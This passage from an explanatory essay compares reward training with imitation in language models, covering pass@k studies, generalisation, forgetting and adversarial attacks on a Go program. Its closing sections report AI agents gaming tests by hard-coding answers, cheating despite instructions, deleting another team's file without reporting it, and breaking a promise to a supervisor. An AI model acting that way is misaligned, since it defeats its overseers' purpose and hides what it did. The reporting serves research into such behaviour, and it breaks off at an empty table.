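Several researchers replied that reward can do more if training lasts longer or starts differently. ProRL, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, continued reinforcement learning for thousands of steps and added measures to keep the model's answers varied. The ProRL paper reports that the model learned to solve puzzles it couldn't solve before. The starting model had already imitated DeepSeek-R1, so it wasn't a plain base model.

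When Wu and colleagues retested a ProRL model, they found real but limited gains. On difficult graph-colouring puzzles, it succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. Across 3,404 questions of many kinds, the trained model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model however many attempts they allowed.

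Some of these gains and losses must be due to luck. If two models each solve a question about once in $n$ attempts, and each makes $n$ attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained one succeeds and the same chance that only the other does. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and losses were 3.6 times as common as gains. More training doesn't fully solve the problem. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's improvement eventually stalled and that the model sometimes got worse.

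In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present a clearer case of a new ability. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes a programming language they invented, based on a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry. In one group of tasks, a model must write a program that accepts every tape with a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, wrote no fully correct program in 128 attempts at each task. After training, it solved all the test tasks.

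The reward had to change during training:

1. With a reward only for passing every test, the model didn't improve, because all its attempts failed.
2. With a reward for the share of tests passed, it improved at first but then stalled, and almost none of its programs passed every test.
3. When Sun and colleagues used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to pass or fail, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct for about 450 more steps. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

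Partial credit also worked in an experiment by Clay and colleagues on a single AIME problem, which their model solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. Rewarding five intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2%, and the model sometimes took a different route from the solution the researchers had in mind. Someone had to know those five steps to reward them, so people's knowledge of the solution still guided the model, but through the reward instead of an example to copy.

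Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reintroduced imitation more directly. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, up to 256, and picked about 20 that it barely solved or narrowly failed to solve. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to these problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times.

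Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. About 60 worked solutions is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that developers use in ordinary distillation. The result shows that a little imitation and a lot of practice can work well together, but it isn't evidence that reward alone would have produced the new solutions.

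### What counts as already present

All these studies need a way to decide whether an ability was there before training, and pass@k can't fully settle it. A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so, as Wu and colleagues note, every finite answer has some chance of appearing, however small. Yue and colleagues accept that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

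To call an ability "already present" before training, one has to say how many attempts the model gets to show it. If any chance above zero counted, reinforcement learning could never create an ability. AlphaGo Zero's first network played almost at random, so it had some chance of playing a perfect game of Go, but nobody would say that its training only brought out a skill it already had.

Yue and colleagues chose limits between 128 and 1,024 attempts, which they considered feasible. These limits make sense for a programmer who can test every attempt and keep one that passes. But a model that is right once in 256 attempts is nearly useless to someone who can't check the answers, because they can't tell which attempt is right. Raising its success rate to 60% gives that person something new, even if the model could already produce every solution.

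A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model's true success rate is zero. If Qwen3-4B failed 128 times at each of DELTA's 100 test tasks, or 12,800 times in all, its true success rate was probably below 0.024%. Even if the rate was above zero, training would still have multiplied it more than 4,000 times, and calling that "selection" leaves out most of what the model had to learn.

### Experiments with a known starting point

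Nobody knows exactly what is in the pretraining data of most large models, so it is hard to tell which skills a model had before reward training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by pretraining small models themselves. They generated arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations to solve, then trained the models by reward on problems of various lengths. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

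Zhang and colleagues found that reward improved the models' first attempts on problems of two to ten operations but never their pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. When Zhang and colleagues gave rewards on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the models' ability.

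Pretraining also had to include at least a little of the relevant material. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data made up of two-operation problems set in a second context, for example a school instead of a zoo. When the share was 0.1% or less, later training with rewards did not teach the models to solve problems in that context. At 1%, the models learned to solve even those that took 20 operations.

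Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier studies therefore don't really conflict. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming thoroughly, so reward adds little when a model gets many attempts. DELTA's invented language left much more to learn. This is a convincing account of most of the results, though their models had only 100 million parameters and the problems involved only arithmetic. It also suggests training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

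*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, a controlled study from July 2026, traced how a new strategy forms. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a network on a puzzle with rules for replacing groups of letters, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it got a reward only if the final letter was right and its steps were in the proper format. On the harder puzzles, applying one rule at a time would take more text than the network could write, so it needed shortcuts.

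For about the first 5,000 rounds, the network mainly got better at using single rules. Then it began to combine them, for instance by replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, which is valid because the rules turn "bae" into "bc" and then "bc" into "a". By about round 12,500, these combined steps were more common than single ones, and the network reused many of them across puzzles. It also learned to apply separate rules at the same time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network had solved none of 32 puzzles, with 1,024 attempts at each. After training, it could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 attempts.

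Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the network to imitate its own successful attempts. The copy improved faster at first but then stopped improving, because it had learned many invalid shortcuts. An attempt can end on the right letter despite containing an invalid step, and the copy learns to imitate the whole attempt, including that step.

GRPO can discourage such a step because it also learns from failures. Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. Using the weights from before, the total push on the shortcut is

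$$2\times 1.73-9\times 0.58\approx -1.7$$

GRPO therefore makes the shortcut less likely, while copying the four successes makes it more likely. Training a model to copy its own successes is a form of reinforcement learning, as Davis and Recht showed, but it doesn't use the information in the failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model could find valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before, and it applied its shortcuts to new variables. In both cases the model built a new method from steps it already knew, so it didn't create the method from nothing. But "bringing out" is also a poor description, because the whole method had been practically out of reach before training.

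Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, turns this distinction into two measurements to make before training. One is how often the model produces a complete solution. The other is how well it carries out each necessary step when someone sets the step up for it. Qu then separates three situations:

- If the model knows the steps and sometimes produces complete solutions, reward can amplify them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's progress on AIME fits this description, at least for the many problems its base model could sometimes solve.
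- If it knows the steps but almost never puts them together, it has to learn to compose them, as in the letter puzzles.
- If it doesn't know some of the steps, it has to acquire them, and reward alone gives it little help. More pretraining, worked examples or a teacher would be a better start.

The boundary between new and old abilities depends on how many attempts a developer can run and on how someone divides a solution into steps. A model might also solve a problem in a way the tester never thought of.

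In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve with reward, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest number of examples of how to combine the steps, they produced a few complete solutions, and reward then improved them substantially.

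## Whether training by reward generalises better than training on examples

Most of those experiments tested models on problems much like the ones in their training. A robust system must also cope when the task changes, and many researchers think training by reward prepares a model for this better than training on examples. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave this view its slogan in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.

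### A card game and a city walk

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and pictures, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In one task, a card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. With a king and three twos, for example, the old rule allows $10\times2+2+2$, while the new one requires a formula such as $(13-2/2)\times2$.

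In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learned to choose turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it had to use relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

Both methods started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues then gave each method the same amount of computation. Under the new rules, the models scored as follows (the card game figures are the share of hands solved, and the navigation figures the share of correct steps):

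| Task | Shared start | After more examples | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Training by reward also generalised better when the rules stayed fixed and the pictures changed. After training on routes in New York, the reward-trained model's score on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while the example-trained model's score fell to 11.1%.

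Training by reward scored higher in every comparison, but most of the gap under the new rules came from a sharp drop in the score of the model trained on examples. In the card game, reward training added only three or four points. Part of that gain depended on letting the model try again after a checking program reported its errors. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one try in the text version, reward training improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten tries.

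Reward training also depended on imitation. Without any supervised fine-tuning, the base model produced rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and reward training failed. Reward training also failed when it started from a model that had been fine-tuned too much, which kept applying the old card values.

### When the instructions never change

A model trained on examples that scores 1.3% in navigation does worse than one that turns at random. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such models still have the skill but have learned to ignore the instructions. They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

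Qwen2.5-7B learned Sokoban from correct moves labelled "up", "down", "left" and "right", and succeeded 98% of the time. When instructed to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, it never succeeded. Lin and colleagues then tested a version in which the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it was still choosing good moves but giving them the wrong names.

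This resembles the brake-light problem. The instructions were identical in every training example, so nothing in the data showed that they mattered. Lin and colleagues fixed this by choosing four random words as the commands for each example and explaining them in the prompt. The imitator then succeeded 84% to 92% of the time with commands it had never seen.

In the card game, varied instructions alone raised the Qwen model's score from 25% to 70% when face cards counted as 7, but only from 6% to 7% under Chu and colleagues' own test rule. That rule introduces numbers above 10, which the training hands lacked, so the model must do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the cards differently. When the examples also included written-out reasoning, the score rose to 89%, compared with 80% for a model trained by reward.

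Fixed instructions therefore explain only part of the original failure, and answers without reasoning explain much of the rest. A Llama model still did better with reward training on hands of five cards, solving 37% compared with 23% after imitation. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which probably raises all the scores a little.

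### Stopping too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found another reason why models trained on examples can appear to have only memorised them. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, little better at other subjects, and worse at following instructions.

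Over eight passes through the training data, several of the model's other abilities fell at first and then rose above their starting level. Its score on graduate-level science questions went from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%. Repetition was part of the reason. With the number of updates fixed, the model scored 59.9% in science after eight passes over 2,500 problems, compared with 46.8% after one pass over all 20,480.

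The kind of example also mattered. Training on lower-quality solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, reduced the science score to 38.4%. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised it to 53.0%, although the game contains no science. Ren and colleagues suggest that ways of working, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, carry over. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but got little of the benefit.

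After training on examples that included reasoning, models complied more often with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". This increase was much smaller when the examples left out the reasoning.

Ren and colleagues' results show that imitation can generalise, but not whether it generalises as well as training by reward. The two methods may also differ in which problems the model learns from. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so training concentrates on those of middling difficulty without anyone selecting them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes reward's advantage partly to the training data and proposes filtering the examples used for imitation to narrow the gap.

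### Matching the number of attempts

Hou and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions outside mathematics, including science, planning, flight booking and everyday physics. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

Imitating one correct answer per problem achieved much less, but the comparison was uneven. During reward training the model made eight attempts at each problem and learned from the failures too. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the set of examples in stages, first to the roughly 39,600 correct attempts that had occurred during reward training, and then to all 138,000 attempts. They generated the examples with either the reward-trained model itself or Qwen3-14B, a stronger model:

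| Examples to imitate | From the reward-trained model | From Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| 138,000 attempts | 43.7 | 36.7 |

Training by imitation on the full set of examples from the reward-trained model did as well as training by reward. Training on a mixture with 10% of the examples from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4. Its lead of 0.6 over training by reward is about the size of the statistical error, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, though they describe the mixture as better.

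The full set included about 98,600 attempts with wrong final answers. These probably did little harm because most of their reasoning was sound. Two other language models rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of the failed attempts sampled.

The number of different attempts mattered more than the amount of training. When Hou and colleagues kept the computation fixed but trained repeatedly on a smaller set, scores outside mathematics fell. Their large set already contains eight attempts at each problem, so this does not necessarily contradict Ren and colleagues' result about repetition. A model may learn most from several different solutions to the same problem.

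Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit to rare techniques. They used a language model to label the techniques in each solution and found 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. Many were uncommon, and larger sets of solutions contained more of these. A model trained only on solutions that used common techniques successfully used rare ones 40 times on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, compared with 108 times for a model trained on ordinary examples.

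A proof about a very small network supports the claim that training by reward generalises better. When the network imitates examples, it learns each method roughly in proportion to how often the method appears, so it learns rare methods badly. A reward for any correct answer doesn't favour common methods, so the network learns all the methods equally. But the proof assumes that the network starts out equally likely to use each method. Real base models start out much more likely to use some methods than others, and the pass@k results suggest that reward often widens this gap.

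### What the average hides

The MMLU-Pro scores cast doubt on the whole comparison. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing would earn about 10%, but the model that imitated one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. To score that low by choosing wrong options, it would have to identify the right ones and avoid them. More likely, it no longer gave its answers in the format the scoring program expected. Hou and colleagues don't explain the score.

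The untrained model scored only 9.2%, and the reward-trained model scored 45.7%. Part of this apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore be better presentation of answers. Four of the 12 tests, including MMLU-Pro and a harder variant of it, account for almost nine-tenths of the gain from reward training. On the other eight, reward training raised the average score by 1.7 points. Training on one example answer per problem lowered that average by 0.1 points when the examples came from the reward-trained model and by 1.3 points when they came from Qwen3-14B.

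The methods stay in the same order, but the differences between them are small. Losing the ability to answer in the requested form is a real failure, much like that of the Sokoban player that kept writing "up". But it differs from being unable to reason about science, and better instructions or a few examples in the right format might repair it.

### Forgetting old skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much catastrophic forgetting each method causes. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that were equally good at the new task. Reward training left the old abilities almost unchanged, while imitation reduced them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

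They say this is because reward training changes the model less. They measure the change on questions from the new task, using the same kind of divergence as in the pretraining loss, here $\sum_y q(y)\log(q(y)/\pi_0(y))$, where $q$ gives the model's new probabilities and $\pi_0$ its original ones.

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, correctly in one wording 40% of the time, and correctly in another wording 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the two correct wordings, the model uses them 80% and 20% of the time. Its KL divergence from the original model is then $\log 2\approx0.69$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If a demonstrator always uses the rarer wording, a perfect imitator is also always right, but its divergence is $\log 10\approx2.30$.

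Reward training tends to keep a model close to where it started because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, it reaches the policy closest to the starting model among those that are always correct. Imitation moves the model towards the answers in the examples, however far they are from its own.

They tested the explanation on a small network that had to classify pictures of digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture. Divergence predicted forgetting very well in this network ($R^2=0.96$, using the formula with $q$ and $\pi_0$ exchanged) and less well in the language models ($R^2=0.71$). For the small network, they could also calculate which correct labels would change it least, and a network trained to imitate those labels forgot less than one trained by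 reward.

Other researchers had attributed the advantage of training by reward to learning from wrong answers. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot roughly as little as a model trained with GRPO. A model trained with a method that used another model's wrong answers forgot roughly as much as one trained by ordinary imitation. Practising on its own outputs, rather than learning from wrong answers, therefore protected the model's old skills.

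Nobody yet knows why a large change on one task damages unrelated skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues studied only models of moderate size. Staying close to the original model also doesn't guarantee flexibility. Lin and colleagues penalised their imitators for moving away from it, which helped with changed instructions, but less than varying the instructions did. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding still matters for continual learning, because a system that loses a little of its old ability with every new task can't go on learning for long.

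### Copying a stronger model

DeepSeek's engineers compared the two methods on a harder task, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, by reward for more than 10,000 steps. They trained another copy only on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. The copy trained by reward solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the copy trained on examples solved 72.6%. The copy trained on examples also scored higher in programming (57.2% to 40.2%) and graduate-level science (62.1% to 55.0%).

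The likely reason is exploration, because DeepSeek-R1 is about twenty times larger and could find solutions that the smaller model would rarely have produced, leaving reward little to strengthen. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters improved little on AIME problems when trained by reward, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3%. DeepSeek used plain copying in this comparison, not on-policy distillation.

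DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper and better way to train a small model, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning. The first conclusion is right for a developer who already has a strong teacher model, but the comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a reasoning model trained without distillation from another developer's model. The team pretrained it on data from people, removing AI-generated text as far as possible, and it had seen no worked reasoning by other AI systems when its reinforcement learning began. One of the team's principles is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The team accepts that distillation is faster, but argues that a distilled model lacks the robustness and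 steerability it needs to keep improving through a long period of reinforcement learning.

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so a developer can build a strong reasoning model without copying a competitor's. Testing the claim about robustness, however, would require applying the same reinforcement learning to an otherwise identical model that had first been distilled. The existing evidence is mixed. Chu and colleagues couldn't use reinforcement learning to recover a model's performance after too much training on examples, but NVIDIA's ProRL started from a distilled model and improved it for thousands of steps before progress stalled.

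Microsoft's objection is also limited to inheriting abilities from someone else's model, whose training the team didn't control. Microsoft's own model still learned from human text by imitation, and Microsoft AI used self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher.

### Second-hand consequences

In most of these studies, the models that succeeded by imitation were trained on the output of a model that had learned from reward. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a Qwen model that they had first trained by reward on the same puzzles, and kept only its correct answers. Ren and colleagues also kept only correct solutions, from a larger Qwen model whose developers had used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its student on the output of R1, which had also learned from reward. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a reward-trained model's answers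 forgot no more than its teacher had.

A model that learns from such examples benefits from the consequences of another system's actions, much as a cook benefits from the Tukanoan recipe for manioc without having been poisoned. Examples can reflect these second-hand consequences either because the system that wrote them learned from results or because someone checked the examples and threw away the failures.

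In Hou and colleagues' experiments, who wrote the examples mattered far more than whether the answers were right. About 71% of the attempts in their largest set had wrong final answers, and replacing about 10,000 of these with correct ones barely changed the student's score, from 43.7 to 43.4. Using examples written by Qwen3-14B instead of the reward-trained model lowered the score by seven points. Part of the reason may be that the reward-trained model had started as a copy of the student, so its solutions were easier for the student to learn.

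Correct examples were also not enough in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Their answer-only examples were valid solutions found by search programs, yet the models that copied them failed when the rules changed. A correct formula contains almost no information about the search that produced it. A reward-trained model's reasoning includes much more of the process of finding an answer, including steps the model learned to take because they had worked.

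The slogan is therefore wrong about supervised fine-tuning as a method, since the same learning rule can produce a rigid model or a flexible one. But Hou and colleagues haven't shown that imitation alone is enough, because their best model trained by imitation needed examples from a model that had already been trained by reward. A fairer test would use good worked reasoning by people, or by a model that had never learned from reward. Ren and colleagues' poor results with NuminaMath don't show whether imitation alone is enough, because those solutions differed from the others in several ways.

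Once one system has learned from the consequences of its attempts, many others can copy it without repeating the exploration. DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and none of them needed reinforcement learning of its own. But the examples cover only what R1 had learned to do. For a task R1 fails at, some system would have to make new attempts and find out which ones work before others had anything useful to copy.

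## How learning from consequences fails

Trial and error gathers information slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how slowly in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model can compare its prediction with the right answer at every token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16 bits of information. Ord puts the usual figure at about 3 bits, because the earlier text makes the next token fairly predictable.

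A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This equals 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99, because the result is then rarely surprising. A model that is already right 99% of the time therefore learns very little from each further attempt, which is a problem for developers who need it to be more reliable.

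Attempts are also long. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a result, it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person 90 minutes, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, so each token provides roughly a millionth of the information it would in pretraining. He quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that a single bit per project is "a slow way to make progress" if each project lasts a month.

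Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may not absorb all the information in a text, and much of that information is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Partial credit can also raise the ceiling for reward. The quality of the information matters at least as much as the quantity. In the Java example, the recorded patch contained many bits about the programmer's choice of words, yet the imitation loss was still lower for a patch that didn't compile than for a correct one, a mistake that one test run would have exposed.

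Sutton answered this worry by saying that an agent learns from everything it senses, and an error message that names the faulty line does contain far more than one bit. But in REINFORCE and GRPO, the message only helps the model choose its next step, and the reward alone determines the direction of the update. To learn from the message directly, the model would have to train on predicting it, much as Dreamer 4 learned to predict the next image. Sutton's reply is therefore a good defence of the agents he wants to build, but it applies less well to language models trained by reward in the usual way.

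Ord thinks reward training has succeeded despite this because it produces great skill in a narrow area. He expects it to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that earlier models gained from pretraining. Patel raised a similar point with Sutton, citing MuZero, a DeepMind program that needed separate training for each game. Sutton answered that its developers hadn't been trying to build a single agent that could play every game. But he conceded that researchers have no good automatic method for making what a system learns in one situation carry over to another, and said this was true of deep learning in general.

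Hou and colleagues' results give some support to Ord's expectation, since reward training on mathematics did little to improve scores on most of their tests in other subjects. But Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting showed that a narrow gain need not weaken other skills.

In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that reward training needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation when it answers. The research group Epoch AI objected in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Models have also kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, so his ceilings are a poor guide to the speed of progress.

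### Attempts that cost too much

For some tasks, a system can't afford thousands of attempts at all. Suppose an agent looks after databases and can update them in two ways. One destroys a database once in 1,000 updates and the other once in 2,000. For the difference between the two rates to be twice its standard error, the agent has to try each method about

$$n\approx\frac{4\,(0.001+0.0005)}{(0.001-0.0005)^2}=24{,}000$$

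times. By then it will have destroyed about 36 databases. An engineer could have warned it in a sentence.

Agents already make mistakes that nobody can undo. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a page by the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An automatic classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as involving irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about routine work, so the figure doesn't show how often agents cause such harm. Still, a developer wouldn't want an agent to learn caution by making such mistakes on a customer's computer.

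A simulator makes mistakes cheap, as it did for Waymo's driving policy, but only the kinds of mistake that its builders thought to include.

Learning from consequences is also difficult when the consequences are delayed. Temporal difference learning lets a system that runs a company treat the first customer as progress, provided its value function is right about how much customers matter. To learn that from results, the system would need the histories of many companies, and each company it ran itself would take ten years. It could use records of other people's companies instead, but then it would be learning by watching again, and early customers may be linked to success in those records only because the founders who found them had better products.

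Developers can avoid the wait by rewarding something that happens sooner, such as sales in the first month, but that signal is further from what they want.

### Positions that self-play never reached

Go has none of these difficulties, since games are quick, mistakes are harmless and the score is exact. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary learned from the results of its games against KataGo, while KataGo stayed fixed.

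A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary first learned to set up positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

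The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Searching further ahead helps only a little. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used ten million search steps per move, which would take over an hour a move on an expensive home computer.

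The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but its trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

Self-play probably explains the blind spot. If KataGo evaluates an endangered ring as safe, its opponent, another copy of KataGo, will too and won't attack it. The ring survives, so KataGo never gets the loss that would correct its evaluation.

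KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The improved program beat the old adversary easily, until Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two more defences. In one, they alternately trained the attacker and KataGo for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design, and trained it by self-play from scratch. Newly trained ring attacks had these results:

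| Defence | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None against rings (2022) | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Practice with rings, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

At 512 search steps, the December 2023 version also lost 91% of its games to an unrelated attack in which it pointlessly gave away two stones.

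In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat nearly every attack it had met, but it lost again to rings with a slightly different shape or different stones inside. People hardly notice the difference between these rings. The defence still made attacks take more computation. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096.

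These results show that accurate feedback and millions of attempts are not enough to make a system robust against opponents. They don't show that learning from consequences has to fail, because the adversaries learned from consequences too. KataGo lacked opponents unlike itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population, as AlphaStar's developers did with their league, or letting the program keep learning while people attack it, which is close to what Sutton wants. However, producing varied opponents takes a lot of computation, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. The experiments also don't show whether a program that only imitated people would be safer.

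### Passing the test without doing the task

In Go, the score measures what the players want, but most rewards only approximate what their designers want. A system can then earn the reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that finds the median of a list, and a test checks that `median([5, 1, 3])` returns 3. The agent can sort the list and take the middle value, or it can write `if numbers == [5, 1, 3]: return 3`. Both programs pass and earn a reward of 1, so training strengthens both equally. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, reports explicit cases of it in two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents sometimes cheat even when told not to, and mention those instructions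 in their reasoning.

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% of runs. Gray Swan counts both overstepping a boundary and fooling a test as cheating. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

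The comparison can't show that reward training caused the high rates, because the models differ in size, data and safety training as well as in how much they learned from reward. Rates vary widely even within one company, with two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scoring 8.0% and 18.6%. OpenAI attributes the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as the winner, to changes ranging from its pretraining data to the grading in its reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would need to compare one model at different points in its reward training.

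### Siding with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the program that scores the model's answers. They used checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to raise its capabilities and included no safety training.

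Reward-seeking is hard to observe because it usually looks like good behaviour. If the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the model false beliefs that set the two against each other:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
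2. They wrote a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on each set, using ordinary next-token prediction.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

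| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
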